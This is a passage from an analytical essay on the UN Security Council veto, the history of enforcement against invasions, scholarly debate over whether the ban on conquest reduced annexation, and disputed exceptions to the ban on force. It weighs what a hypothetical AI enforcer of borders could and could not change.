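| China | 22 | 2 | 19 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 0 |
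| Total | 320 | 60 | 88 |

Russia cast two vetoes and China one in September and October 2026, bringing the totals to at least 158 for Russia, 23 for China and 323 overall. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the UN Security Council Do?* (2026) gives higher figures as of August, 162 for Russia and 95 for the United States. Totals vary because one blocked draft can receive several vetoes, and because some lists include votes in private meetings on choosing a Secretary-General.

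Much of the Soviet lead in vetoes comes from the UN's early years, when Moscow repeatedly vetoed membership applications in response to what it saw as a Western effort to bar socialist states. Excluding votes on membership, the Soviet Union and Russia have cast 105 vetoes and the United States 87. The United States cast its first veto only in 1970. It had little need for one before then because Western governments and their supporters had enough votes to defeat proposals they opposed.

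These vetoes blocked 265 proposals, while the Council had adopted 2,815 resolutions by the end of January 2026, according to the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *United Nations Security Council voting data* (2026). This comparison understates the veto's effect. Diplomats often drop or weaken a draft when they expect a veto, so the most contentious proposals never reach a vote. Security Council Report mentions Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan as cases where this "pocket veto" prevented meaningful action during atrocities. Nobody yet knows how many such threats there have been, and Security Council Report suggests that a university or think tank should start documenting them.

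Vetoes blocked ten drafts in the 1990s and 37 between 2015 and 2024, more than in the previous 25 years combined. *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace* (Sievers and Daws, 2025) sorts the vetoes since 2000 by subject, and they largely follow alliances. All but two of the American vetoes concerned Israel or the Palestinians. Of Russia's 39, 18 concerned Syria, whose government was Moscow's ally, and six concerned Ukraine. China's vetoes between 2007 and 2025 all accompanied Russian ones. France and the United Kingdom have not used the veto since 1989, but they had clients before then. Together with the United States, they vetoed ten drafts on South Africa and its occupation of Namibia between 1974 and 1981, when all three had strong economic ties with the apartheid government.

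Permanent members have also used the veto to protect themselves after sending their forces abroad. The examples below come from the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's list of Security Council vetoes.

| Where a permanent member used force | Date of the veto | Who vetoed |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt (the Suez crisis) | 30 October 1956 | France and the United Kingdom |
| Hungary | 4 November 1956 | Soviet Union |
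| Czechoslovakia | 22 August 1968 | Soviet Union |
| Afghanistan | 7–9 January 1980 | Soviet Union |
| Grenada | 27–28 October 1983 | United States |
| Libya (air strikes) | 21 April 1986 | United States, with France and the United Kingdom |
| Panama | 23 December 1989 | United States, with France and the United Kingdom |
| Ukraine | 25 February 2022 | Russia |

Four of the five permanent members appear in the right-hand column. The Council has never adopted sanctions or authorised force against any of the five.

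### The two invasions the Council fought

Since 1990 the Council has authorised force in more than a dozen crises. There is no agreed total, because many peacekeeping missions now have limited permission to use force and lists differ on which to include. Nearly all of these operations dealt with civil wars, coups or collapsed states, as in Somalia, Bosnia, Haiti and Rwanda. In its whole history, the Council has only twice called on states to fight a government that had invaded its neighbour.

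North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950. The Soviet Union had boycotted the Council since January because China's seat still belonged to the nationalist government on Taiwan rather than the new communist government in Beijing. With the Soviet delegate absent, the Council found a breach of the peace on the day of the invasion. Two days later, after President Truman had ordered American ships and aircraft into action, it recommended that members help South Korea repel the attack. In July it asked them to place their forces under American command. The Soviet Union protested that resolutions adopted in its absence were invalid, since the Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members. Few governments accepted the argument. The Soviet delegate returned in August, and from then on the Council could do little about the war.

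Korea also gave some support to the founders' fears, because enforcement against a small state led to fighting with a large one. In October 1950 the UN forces went beyond repelling the invasion and advanced into the North, with the General Assembly's encouragement. Communist China then entered the war against them, and the fighting continued until 1953.

The Kuwait case followed the Charter's sequence much more closely. Iraq invaded on 2 August 1990, and the Council demanded its withdrawal the same day. Four days later the Council imposed a trade embargo, and within the month it allowed navies to stop ships that tried to evade the embargo. On 29 November it authorised states cooperating with Kuwait to use all necessary means if Iraq had not left by 15 January 1991. Twelve members voted in favour, Cuba and Yemen voted against, and China abstained. After the vote, the United States cut its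 aid to Yemen. A coalition under American command began bombing two days after the deadline and drove Iraq out by the end of February.

No permanent member present in the Council was willing to veto action against either invader. In 1950 this was an accident of the Soviet boycott. In 1990 it reflected a change in Soviet policy, because Mikhail Gorbachev's government wanted good relations with Washington more than it wanted to protect Iraq, an old customer for Soviet weapons. In both cases the United States was also ready to fight and had the means. The Council gave the Kuwait operation its legal basis, its deadline and much of its support from other countries, but it could not have provided an army if the United States had stayed out.

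### Invasions the Council left alone

In the autumn of 1956, vetoes blocked Security Council resolutions on two invasions within a week. Israel attacked Egypt on 29 October under a secret plan with Britain and France, which wanted to regain control of the Suez Canal. Britain and France, both permanent members of the Council, vetoed two draft resolutions the next day and then sent in their own forces. On 4 November, Soviet tanks entered Budapest to crush an uprising and remove a government that had announced it was leaving the Soviet alliance. The Soviet Union vetoed a draft resolution on the invasion the same day.

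The Council referred both crises to the General Assembly under Uniting for Peace, a procedure the Assembly had created in November 1950 to get around the Soviet veto over Korea. If disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from acting, the Assembly can take up the matter at once and recommend collective measures, including armed force in response to a breach of the peace or aggression. The Council's referral is procedural, so it can't be vetoed, and a majority of the Assembly can also convene a session itself. The Assembly's recommendations need a two-thirds majority and are not binding. It has used the procedure to recommend force only once, in February 1951, when it asked states to assist the UN action in Korea, and lawyers still disagree about whether that added anything to the Council's earlier decisions.

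In 1956 the Assembly used Uniting for Peace to call for withdrawal from both Egypt and Hungary. Britain and France stopped fighting within days and had left Egypt by the end of the year, replaced by an Assembly force, the UN's first armed peacekeepers. The Soviet Union stayed in Hungary and installed a new government. The procedure worked where a stronger state was already willing to apply pressure, and the votes themselves can hardly explain the difference. The United States opposed the Suez operation and refused to help defend the pound against a run until Britain agreed to leave. Nobody had comparable leverage over the Soviet Union, and no Western government would risk a nuclear war over Hungary.

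Indonesia's invasion of East Timor shows that enforcement can be selective even without a veto. Portugal was withdrawing from its colony when Indonesian troops landed on 7 December 1975. The Council unanimously called on Indonesia to withdraw without delay and repeated the call the following April. It made no finding under Article 39 and imposed no sanctions when Indonesia ignored these calls. Indonesia was a large anti-communist state that Western governments valued. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, then the American ambassador to the UN, wrote in his memoirs that the State Department had wanted the organisation to prove ineffective and that he had worked to that end with some success. Indonesia remained for 24 years. In 1999, after militias had attacked the population for voting for independence, the Council authorised an Australian-led force, which Indonesia had agreed to let in.

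In the Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice decided that the United States had broken the law. Under Article 94 of the Charter, a state that wins a case can ask the Security Council to give effect to the judgment if the loser does not comply. Nicaragua did so, but on 28 October 1986 the United States vetoed a draft resolution that called for full and immediate compliance. Eleven members voted for it, and France, Thailand and the United Kingdom abstained. The draft proposed no sanctions or troops, so the founders' fear of a great-power war cannot justify the veto.

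That fear is far more relevant to Ukraine. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia launched its full-scale invasion, eleven Security Council members supported a draft resolution deploring the aggression, but Russia vetoed it. The Council then referred the matter to the General Assembly, using the Uniting for Peace procedure for the first time in forty years. The Assembly voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to deplore the invasion and demand withdrawal. The International Court of Justice ordered Russia to suspend its military operations, but Russia did not comply. In September, Russia vetoed a draft condemning its referendums in the occupied regions.

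Jager (2026), an American army officer writing for the US Army War College's online journal, argues that a Council resolution could have produced a more unified response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, as one did over Kuwait. This is plausible for sanctions, since binding ones would have put pressure on China, India and Brazil, which weakened the Western measures by maintaining or expanding their trade with Russia. It is much less plausible for force. Russia has thousands of nuclear weapons, and the governments that armed Ukraine were careful throughout not to fight Russia themselves, so the Council would probably not have sent an army even without the veto.

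The Assembly could still take some steps without Russia's cooperation. In November 2022 it recommended a register of the damage caused by the invasion, and six months later the Council of Europe, a regional organisation separate from the European Union, set one up in The Hague. The register may matter if Russia ever pays compensation, but it puts no pressure on Russian forces to leave.

### Bias, weakness or caution?

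These cases suggest three reasons why the Council may not act. It may favour some states over others. It may lack troops, money or volunteers. Or it may judge, sometimes correctly, that intervention would do more harm than good. An AI enforcer's overwhelming strength would largely solve the lack of resources and lessen the risk of doing more harm than good, but it would do nothing to prevent favouritism.

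In *Where Do the Peacekeepers Go?* (2003), the political scientists Michael Gilligan and Stephen John Stedman looked for these motives in a larger sample of civil wars. They found that the UN was more likely to send peacekeepers when a war had killed more people, and less likely when the government had a large army. The first result suggests that need matters. The second suggests that the UN is cautious, but a government with a strong army is also better able to refuse a mission, since peacekeepers normally need the host's consent. Wars in Asia were also less likely to receive a mission, which neither need nor army size explained.

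Kyle Beardsley and Holger Schmidt tested for bias more directly in *Following the Flag or Following the Charter?* (2012). They examined the UN's involvement in international crises between 1945 and 2002, and found that measures of a crisis's severity and risk of escalation explained that involvement better than measures of the permanent members' own interests.

This evidence and the veto record seem to conflict because they measure different things. UN involvement includes mediators, observers and calls for a ceasefire, which require little commitment and which permanent members often accept even when a friend is at fault. The UN was involved in this broad sense in East Timor, Hungary and Suez. But the permanent members' interests seem to dominate decisions about whether to coerce the aggressor. There are too few invasions to settle this statistically. Korea and Kuwait are the only two cases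 of full enforcement, and the Soviet absence in the Korean case was a fluke.

The individual cases are more informative. Neither caution nor a lack of troops can explain the veto of a resolution calling for compliance with the Nicaragua judgment. Over East Timor, the Council had not tried sanctions, so it had not reached the limit of its means. Bias explains both cases better. In Hungary and Ukraine, the offender had a veto and a nuclear arsenal, and either would have been enough to prevent military action. An AI system strong enough to neutralise nuclear weapons would change those two cases. Whether it would have acted for Nicaragua or East Timor depends on who wrote its instructions and whether they allowed it to act against themselves and their friends.

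### Attempts to make the veto costlier

Governments that cannot abolish the veto have tried to embarrass those who use it. In 2015, France and Mexico launched a pledge that the permanent members would refrain from using the veto in cases of mass atrocity, and 107 states have joined. A separate code of conduct, signed by 130 states, asks all Council members not to vote against credible action to stop such crimes. Among the permanent members, France supports both initiatives, the United Kingdom supports only the code, and China, Russia and the United States support neither. France and the United Kingdom have not cast a veto for more than three decades.

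In April 2022, two months after the invasion of Ukraine, the Assembly went further and required itself to debate every veto within ten working days, unless it is already holding an emergency session on the subject. Liechtenstein led the effort, and France, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the 83 sponsors. A state that casts a veto may speak first. It does not have to explain itself, although every vetoing state had done so by the end of 2025. By late October 2026 the Assembly had held 21 such meetings, according to Geo News (2026).

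The debates cannot overturn a veto, and they have not obviously made vetoes rarer. In 2024, the second full year under the new rule, vetoes blocked seven drafts, the most since 1986. There might have been more vetoes without the debates, since the number of wars was rising. Denmark argued in one debate that the elected members' unity had helped save cross-border aid to Syria after a Russian veto in July 2022. If so, publicity can sometimes help bring about a compromise when the permanent member has no vital interest at stake.

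Three vetoes in 2026 show that a permanent member can block much more than the use of force. The first came on 7 April, during the war that began in February with American and Israeli strikes on Iran. The Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's trade passes, was largely closed. Bahrain and five other Arab states proposed a draft resolution demanding that Iran stop attacking ships and encouraging states to coordinate defensive measures, such as escorts for merchant ships. Eleven members supported it, Colombia and Pakistan abstained, and China and Russia vetoed it. UN News' *Security Council* (2026) reports that Russia's ambassador complained that the draft did not mention the "illegal attacks" by the United States and Israel.

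Russia had an obvious interest in helping Iran, but the defect it complained about was real. The United States would have vetoed any draft that condemned its strikes, so the Council could consider only texts about Iran's conduct, and Russia and China blocked those too. An enforcer has the same problem whenever it can judge only some of the parties to a war. Even an accurate finding against Iran would have been selective enforcement if the rules had exempted the United States from judgment.

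On 17 September China and Russia vetoed the renewal of a panel of experts that monitored UN sanctions on Iran. The Council's members disagreed about whether the sanctions still existed. Under the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear agreement, if a party complained of a serious breach by Iran, the old sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that vote, so opponents of the sanctions could not block their return. Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback in August 2025. Russia and China replied that the move was invalid and that the sanctions had expired for good in October, as The National reports.

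Russia and China could not veto the return of the sanctions, so they denied that it had happened and then used their ordinary veto against the panel that would have checked compliance. They had already rejected eight candidates for the panel. The Council had also failed to agree on chairs for its sanctions committees in 2026, so the committee for Iran could not work at all. Britain maintained that the sanctions still bound every member. It compared the vote with Russia's veto of March 2024, which had ended 14 years of expert monitoring of sanctions on North Korea. An AI system could take over much of the monitoring, and nobody could stop it by refusing to appoint a chair. But better monitoring would not have settled whether the snapback was valid, because the two sides disagreed about the law and no court had authority to decide between them.

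The 30 October veto on Western Sahara is harder to judge. Morocco moved into the former Spanish colony in 1975, within weeks of the invasion of East Timor, and the Council again asked for a withdrawal but did nothing to enforce it. In 1991 the UN arranged a ceasefire between Morocco and the Polisario Front, the Sahrawi independence movement, and sent a mission to prepare a referendum. The referendum never took place because the parties could not agree on who could vote. In 2026 the United States proposed replacing the mission with a political one that would no longer prepare a referendum. Its draft resolution described autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty as "the only feasible solution" (Lederer 2026, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*).

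Eleven members voted for the American text, three abstained, and Russia vetoed it. *Beyond the Veto*, Gaston's commentary for the UN's university, explains that Russia argued the text prejudged the result of the negotiations. Russia's alternative, a simple one-year extension of the existing mission, received three votes. The United States voted against it, but this did not count as a veto because the draft was already well short of the nine votes it needed. The mission's mandate expired the next day. Russia, a permanent member, had ended a mission it wanted to keep, and observers left a ceasefire line where tension had been growing.

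American diplomats could fairly say that a referendum had been unrealistic for decades and that eleven governments supported a different approach. But their draft would have moved the Council closer to endorsing a state's claim to territory it had taken by force, before the inhabitants had voted on it. Russia was itself occupying parts of Ukraine, yet its veto blocked a text that is hard to reconcile with self-determination. The text would have passed if the Council decided by simple majority.

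## Has the ban reduced conquest, and was enforcement the reason?

In *Who Killed Article 2(4)?* (1970), the American international lawyer Thomas Franck pronounced the Charter's ban on force dead. He reviewed a quarter-century of armed interventions, many of them by the two superpowers in what each regarded as its own region. In 1965 President Johnson defended sending troops to the Dominican Republic as a way to prevent another communist state in the western hemisphere. In 1968 the Soviet Union defended its invasion of Czechoslovakia by arguing that socialist countries could not look on while one of them weakened the socialist system. Franck concluded that a rule like Article 2(4) could do little to control states, because national self-interest, especially that of the superpowers, had usually prevailed over treaty obligations.

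Louis Henkin, another American international lawyer, replied in 1971 that the rule was badly weakened but not dead. He thought it was meant to set a standard of conduct and help deter breaches, and that it had done both. Franck counted breaches and gave most weight to those of the strongest states, while Henkin also credited the rule when governments decided against attacking. Those decisions seldom leave a record, so nobody can count them directly, but researchers can compare how often states took territory by force before and after the law forbade it.

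### How far conquest has declined

The best-known comparison of conquest before and after the ban is by Yale law professors Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro, who summarise it in Gulf News' *Outlawing war, it actually worked*. They date the ban to 1928, when governments signed the Kellogg–Briand Pact. Sixty-three states joined the treaty, which renounced war. Before 1928, international law let a state go to war over a claimed wrong, however flimsy the claim, and keep what it won.

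| Measure | 1816–1928 | Since the Second World War |
|---|---|---|
| Conquests | About one every ten months | 0.26 a year, or one every four years |
| Territory taken | 114,088 square miles a year | 5,772 square miles a year |
| Average state's risk of suffering a conquest | 1.33 per cent a year | 0.17 per cent a year |

At a steady annual risk of 1.33 per cent, a state would expect to lose territory about once in 75 years, compared with about once in 590 years at 0.17 per cent. The risk to each state fell faster than the number of conquests, partly because there are now far more states.

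"Conquest" has a narrow meaning in these figures. Brazeal's *Law, War, and Four Modes of Conflict* explains that Hathaway and Shapiro started from the Correlates of War project, an academic database of conflicts, and compiled 254 cases between 1816 and 2014 in which territory changed hands during a military conflict. They left out cases where a state recovered land whose loss others had never recognised, so the data include Japan's seizure of Manchuria in 1931 but not China's recovery of it in 1945. They also left out interventions that changed or propped up a government without annexing territory, such as the American-backed coup in Iran in 1953 and the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956.

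The figures therefore track only annexation, one of the things Article 2(4) forbids. Permanent members used their own vetoes to shield eight uses of force, from Suez to Ukraine, and only the last involved annexation. Franck could accept every number in the table and still cite the other seven.

Mark Zacher, a political scientist, counted conflicts over territory and how many of them moved a border. *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves* (Goettlich, 2025) reproduces his results. The last column is calculated from them.

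| Period | Territorial conflicts between states | Conflicts that redistributed territory | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1648–1712 | 19 | 15 | 79% |
| 1713–1814 | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| 1815–1917 | 25 | 20 | 80% |
| 1918–1945 | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| 1946–2000 | 40 | 12 | 30% |

States kept fighting over land after 1945. They had 40 such conflicts in 55 years, compared with 25 in the century before 1918, although there were also many more states. But the share of conflicts that moved a border fell from about four in five in the three centuries before 1945 to three in ten afterward.

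Since 1945 very few states have tried to absorb a recognised neighbour whole. North Vietnam took over South Vietnam in 1975, and Iraq tried to annex Kuwait in 1990. Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, studies "state death", a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. Between 1816 and 1945 a state died every three years on average, even though there were only about a third as many states as now. About a quarter of all states died violently in that period.

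By Fazal's definition, however, the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq also caused violent state deaths, though the United States annexed nothing. Since 1945, intervening states have generally replaced governments without changing borders. Goettlich cites Fazal's earlier argument that the ban on annexation has encouraged powerful states to change regimes instead. If so, part of the decline in conquest reflects a switch from annexation to regime change.

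### Did the ban cause the decline?

Conquest began to fall well before the pact, which the average for 1816 to 1928 doesn't show. Nicholas Mulder, in Humanity's *Trade, Statehood, and Conquest*, points out that in Hathaway and Shapiro's own data states conquered nearly nine million square kilometres in the 1880s, over seven million in the 1890s, and much less after that. By the 1920s conquest was back to its level of a century earlier. Mulder finds only two seizures by force between March 1921, when Poland and Soviet Russia made peace, and April 1928. The United States annexed Kingman Reef, a shoal in the Pacific, and Lithuania took the Klaipėda region on the Baltic. The two territories together covered about 2,850 square kilometres, less than 1 per cent of what states had taken in an average year since 1816.

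Hathaway and Shapiro rely more on what happened after the pact. Conquest was no rarer between 1929 and 1948 than before, and the average state's yearly risk of being conquered rose to 1.8 per cent. But after the Second World War nearly all of these conquests were undone, including some made before the war. China got Manchuria back and Ethiopia regained its independence from Italy. Borders returned roughly to where they had been in 1928, which they take as evidence that the pact had deprived later conquests of legal force.

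Brazeal's simpler explanation is that the winners took territory from the losers. The two explanations predict different results in only a few cases. If the pact was decisive, the Allies should have given up what they had taken since 1928, and the defeated states should have kept what they had taken earlier. Neither happened. The Soviet Union kept Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania and gained land from Germany, Poland, Japan, Romania and Finland. Japan lost Korea and Italy lost Libya, both taken before 1928. Hathaway and Shapiro reply that the other Allies regarded the Soviet gains as regrettable deviations, not precedents. That may be true of their attitude, but the few cases that can separate the two explanations fit Brazeal's better.

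In a roundtable on the book (Jackson, Gorman and colleagues, 2019, *Roundtable XXI-15*), the political scientist John Mueller argues that the First World War had already made war between states unacceptable and that the pact merely codified the change. Hathaway and Shapiro reply that the rapid change in law and state practice in the 1930s and 1940s is hard to explain without the pact. This dispute matters less for the Charter than it might seem, because the lasting fall in conquest came after 1945, and Brazeal thinks that anyone who wants a legal explanation for it should credit the Charter.

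Whatever the law contributed, the borders moved back only after the Allies totally defeated Germany, Italy and Japan in the Second World War. This was by far the largest enforcement of a ban on conquest in history. It was also selective, because the Soviet Union, one of the victors, kept the territory it had taken while the losers gave up territory.

Scholars have proposed several other causes for the decline in conquest after 1945. Nuclear weapons made war between great powers too dangerous. Trade let countries buy what they might once have seized. Democracies, which rarely fight each other, became more common. The United States also used its power to support existing borders. Fazal combines some of these causes with the legal ban, arguing that the United States came out of World War II much stronger than its allies and considered enforcing the ban essential to a stable world.

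Hathaway and Shapiro argue that the first two causes, nuclear weapons and trade, work together with the ban. A nuclear-armed state could threaten neighbours into giving up land, but governments have mainly used nuclear weapons to deter attack. Trade is more profitable than conquest partly because other states no longer accept conquests as valid. This is a good reason to think the causes are connected, but it does not establish how much of the decline in conquest is due to the ban.

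The rival causes do not explain the whole record alone either. Most states have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally, yet few have lost territory. World trade was expanding in the 1880s, when conquest was at its peak. Security Council enforcement in Korea and Kuwait may have deterred other invaders, but two cases are weak grounds for explaining the behaviour of nearly two hundred states over eighty years. The ban was probably one of several causes, and nobody has separated its effect from theirs.

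### Small seizures, and an older restraint

States still take small pieces of land by force. *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman, 2020) compiles more comprehensive data on attempted conquests, including failed ones. It finds that attempts to take whole states became rare after 1945, but attempts to take parts of states remained far more common than scholars had realised.

The method of conquest also changed. Before 1945 a conqueror often started a war and then occupied a large territory. Today a state more often seizes a small area quickly and hopes the victim will accept the loss rather than fight, a strategy known as the *fait accompli*. States tend to choose places with few inhabitants and no garrison. Seizures of such places have not become rarer, so Altman infers that states are avoiding war more than they are respecting borders. On this account, the decline of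 war changed conquest, rather than the reverse.

Altman and the Yale professors can both be right about the facts, since a few large conquests can make up most of the area taken while hardly changing the number of attempts. They disagree about the reason for the decline. If governments had fully accepted the rule, they would leave empty islands alone too. But a government that takes an island instead of a province because taking the province would start a war is responding to other states' willingness to fight over provinces, and the rule may be part of the reason they are willing.

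Altman's book *Taking Territory* (2026) extends the data to 175 attempts between 1918 and 2024. According to *Dan Altman* (2026), an announcement from Dartmouth College's Dickey Center, where Altman once worked, the book traces many wars since 1945 to seizures whose planners had wrongly expected no fight. It also finds that the motives are often image, domestic politics and officers' ambitions. Altman and Lee (2022) had already argued in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* that the material or ethnic value of the land explains little. Officers often seize territory because being seen to do so helps them win promotion or political office.

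This complicates the night-watchman proposal, which relies on a warning to deter a rational government. An officer who benefits from the attempt may not mind much if the land is returned the following week, and a warning to the government may come too late if the government did not order the attack.

Governments had trouble controlling their soldiers on distant frontiers long before the Charter. In 1885 Russian troops defeated an Afghan force at Panjdeh, in Central Asia, and brought Russia close to war with Britain, which had promised to defend Afghanistan. Goettlich thinks local officers probably acted without orders. Russia and Britain kept a joint boundary commission at work through the crisis. Once the two countries had settled the border, Russian diplomats gained control over a frontier that soldiers had been pushing forward for decades.

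Panjdeh is part of Goettlich's case that restraint among strong states predates 1945. Between 1815 and 1914, European states took no territory from each other's established colonies, although they had often fought over colonies in the previous century and still fought wars within Europe. No central authority compelled this restraint, which Goettlich calls an "etiquette of thieves" and attributes mainly to shared legal ideas about agreed boundaries and a belief that "civilised" powers had a common mission. These same states used extreme violence against the peoples they colonised and denied that those peoples had any sovereignty to violate.

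The Fashoda crisis of 1898, when a small French expedition tried to establish a claim on the upper Nile, is a weak point in the argument. Goettlich emphasises that Britain and France both took care to argue that they had not violated the other's territory. But Britain was far stronger on the spot and refused to negotiate until the French left, which looks more like coercion than etiquette. Goettlich also concedes that the record would probably not have been perfect if the colonial rivals had gone to war with each other for other reasons.

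Still, the nineteenth century is a warning that a ban on conquest can keep the peace among recognised states while leaving everyone else open to attack. An AI enforcer instructed to protect states would need a list of them, and places that were left off the list, or whose status was disputed, could be as unprotected as colonised peoples were then.

Hathaway and Shapiro's data end in 2014, and the years since have been worse. Uppsala University's conflict data programme, whose records go back to 1946, counted eight armed conflicts between states in 2025, up from two in 2023 and the most in any year on record (*UCDP*, 2026). The total number of conflicts involving at least one state, 65, was also a record. Besides the war in Ukraine, the conflicts between states included fighting between India and Pakistan and between Iran and Israel. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), which uses the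 same data, also lists clashes between Thailand and Cambodia and between Afghanistan and Pakistan.

Most of these conflicts were not attempts to annex territory, and the count includes both brief clashes and a war that killed at least 94,700 people in 2025. They are evidence that the ban on force is under strain, but much weaker evidence on whether conquest is returning, for which Ukraine is the main test.

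### Enforcement without an enforcer

Two of the pact's leading promoters disagreed about whether a ban on war needs force behind it. James Shotwell, a Canadian-born historian, saw the treaty as a step towards law backed by the threat of force. Salmon Levinson, a Chicago lawyer, thought force would defeat the purpose. Stephen Wertheim, a historian in Jackson and colleagues' roundtable, criticises Hathaway and Shapiro for passing over this contradiction. But their book does describe a mechanism between the two positions, which they call outcasting. States enforce a rule by excluding the violator from the benefits of cooperation instead of attacking it.

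Outcasting became possible only when the law of neutrality changed. Under the older law, a state that stayed out of a war had to treat both sides alike, so an embargo against only the aggressor was a breach. Once aggressive war was illegal, outsiders could take sides without fighting. In 1932 the American secretary of state, Henry Stimson, announced that the United States would not recognise Japan's gains in Manchuria, and the League of Nations adopted a similar position.

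States now have a legal duty not to recognize conquests, so even if an occupier controls every town in a province, foreign courts and governments go on treating the province as the victim's. A company that buys a mine there may find its title worthless abroad, and a bank that lends against the land takes the same risk. Sanctions can then hurt the conqueror's whole economy by cutting it off from trade and finance. The threat of sanctions works best against a state that depends heavily on other states and expects them to stay united.

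Brazeal builds on this idea by classifying conflicts according to whether the parties share a law, a judge and an executive that carries out judgments. If they share only a law, each side retaliates for what it regards as the other's breaches, as in a feud. If they also share a judge, the whole community can shun the party the judge finds guilty, which is outcasting. Hathaway and Shapiro's example is medieval Iceland, which had courts but no government to carry out their sentences. The modern world has a law on force but a court with only limited jurisdiction, so it lies somewhere between feud and outcasting. Governments that disagree about who broke the law may therefore impose sanctions on each other.

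The record of non-recognition is mixed, even where the facts were clear. It did not get Japan out of Manchuria. Many states refused for half a century to recognise the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states, but these regained their independence only in 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up. Because their claim had survived, it was easier for them to return as existing states rather than new ones. Britain and France recognised Italy's conquest of Ethiopia while they still hoped for good relations with Italy. Non-recognition can preserve a claim until the balance of power shifts, but only if enough governments keep withholding recognition when they could gain something by granting it.

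Large states are the hardest to shut out, because so many others depend on their markets, energy or protection. As Brazeal notes, Hathaway and Shapiro concede that outcasting often favours stronger states over weaker ones. Outcasting also works poorly against regime change. When an intervening state annexes nothing, other states have no new border to reject, and most eventually need to deal with the new government.

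### What Ukraine shows so far

Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and claimed four more Ukrainian regions in September 2022. Nearly every state rejected the first annexation. The General Assembly voted 143 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to call on states not to recognise the later ones. Non-recognition has denied Russia legal title, but Russia was still occupying Ukrainian land in the autumn of 2026.

Writing before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Hathaway and Shapiro treated the 2014 seizure of Crimea as a rare exception. They calculated that before 1928 states had conquered the equivalent of about eleven Crimeas every year. The seizure was small by that standard, but later events make it look less isolated. Fazal thinks the fairly weak response in 2014 probably emboldened President Putin. The response in 2022 was much stronger, but sanctions did not end the war.

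The Ukrainian army, with weapons from other countries, did more than outcasting to keep Russia from taking all of Ukraine. This fits Fazal's finding that about half the states that died violently after 1816 later came back, and that nationalist resistance was an important predictor of which ones did. Helping a victim resist also enforces the rule without a central enforcer, but the victim suffers most of the harm. Kuwait was spared years of such harm because a coalition expelled Iraq within seven months. Fazal accepts that defending the norm against a nuclear-armed Russia is probably not worth a third world war.

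The refusal to recognise conquered territory may also be weakening. Goettlich observes that the United States has become less insistent on it, and that the US president has threatened to take over Greenland, Canada and the Panama Canal. Goettlich expects states to change how they apply the ban rather than abandon it. One possible result is a rule that protects most borders but lets a few powers make exceptions near their own, which is close to what Franck described in 1970.

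### What a dominant enforcer could add

The clearest gap in enforcement is conquest by a nuclear-armed power. An AI system that could safely disarm any state could drive Russian forces out of Ukraine, as the coalition drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait in 1991. It would add less protection for the many borders that no neighbour is trying to move by force, where law, trade and fear already seem to be enough.

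An AI enforcer could also deal with small seizures, which succeed because victims would rather lose an island than start a war. If it always returned the territory, states could no longer gain by relying on that reluctance. But its instructions would have to specify who was entitled to each place before the seizure, and Fazal counts dozens of open territorial disputes. If they simply protected whoever held a place on the day the enforcer was switched on, it would make every earlier successful seizure permanent, including those that other states have refused for decades to recognise.

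Safer borders have also done harm. Fazal describes research by the political scientist Boaz Atzili, which found that rulers who need not fear invasion can neglect their armies and their states. Mobutu Sese Seko could focus on enriching himself in Zaire partly because no neighbour was likely to annex it. The sociologist Ann Hironaka links the same security to prolonged civil wars, since outsiders who cannot take territory may instead back one side in a weak state's internal conflict. A perfect guarantee of borders would probably strengthen both tendencies unless the enforcer also stopped outsiders from arming rebels.

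Outcasting works only if many governments independently accept that a state has broken the rule, so a false or self-serving accusation tends to fail for lack of support. A dominant enforcer would not face this check, because it could act on its own finding even if it was wrong. Its specification could preserve some of the check by allowing it to reverse a seizure only after a large majority of states had refused to recognise the result. The victim would then have to wait for the vote, and an aggressor with enough allies could prevent it from passing.

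## Which exceptions are disputed, and could they be written down in advance?

An AI enforcer that stopped every foreign army from crossing a border would also stop armies that international law allows to cross. France sent troops to Mali in 2013 at the Malian government's request, and the coalition that freed Kuwait fought inside Iraq with the Security Council's permission. The enforcer's specification would have to list the exceptions to Article 2(4), the Charter's ban on force. The Charter names two exceptions, self-defence and Security Council authorisation. Lawyers add consent, because force that a state has invited is not used against that state. They disagree about how broad these exceptions are and whether there is another for rescuing people from mass killing.

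Specialists have tried to write the exceptions down. *The Virginia-Georgetown Manual Concerning the Use of Force Under International Law* (Graham, 2024) presents the result of a project that two senior scholars, Yoram Dinstein of Israel and John Norton Moore of the United States, began in 2018. The project took six years and produced 56 rules with commentary, including seven on attacks by armed groups, three on consent and one on humanitarian intervention. Dinstein withdrew after a late redraft. Graham describes the rules as an objective assessment of existing law, but accepts that people with other views may not embrace them. All twelve members of the expert group came from North America, western Europe or Israel, which matters because at least one disputed exception divides a mostly Western group of governments from much of the rest of the world.

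### Self-defence

Article 51 preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the necessary measures. Lawyers argue about what counts as an armed attack and whether it must already have begun.

The strict reading of "armed attack" comes from the Nicaragua case, in which the International Court of Justice held that arming a neighbour's rebels does not count as one. A strict threshold keeps border incidents from turning into wars and gives outside powers fewer occasions to join in.

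Stephen Schwebel, the American judge, dissented. He thought Nicaragua had gone far beyond supplying the Salvadoran rebels with weapons, by helping them plan and train and by giving them bases, communications and a refuge for their leaders. He considered this equivalent to an armed attack, and thought the American response was proportionate because it also consisted of support for rebels. The judges also disagreed about the facts. The majority found that some aid had reached the rebels from Nicaraguan territory until early 1981, but was not satisfied that the government was responsible. Schwebel considered the evidence of the government's role irrefutable.

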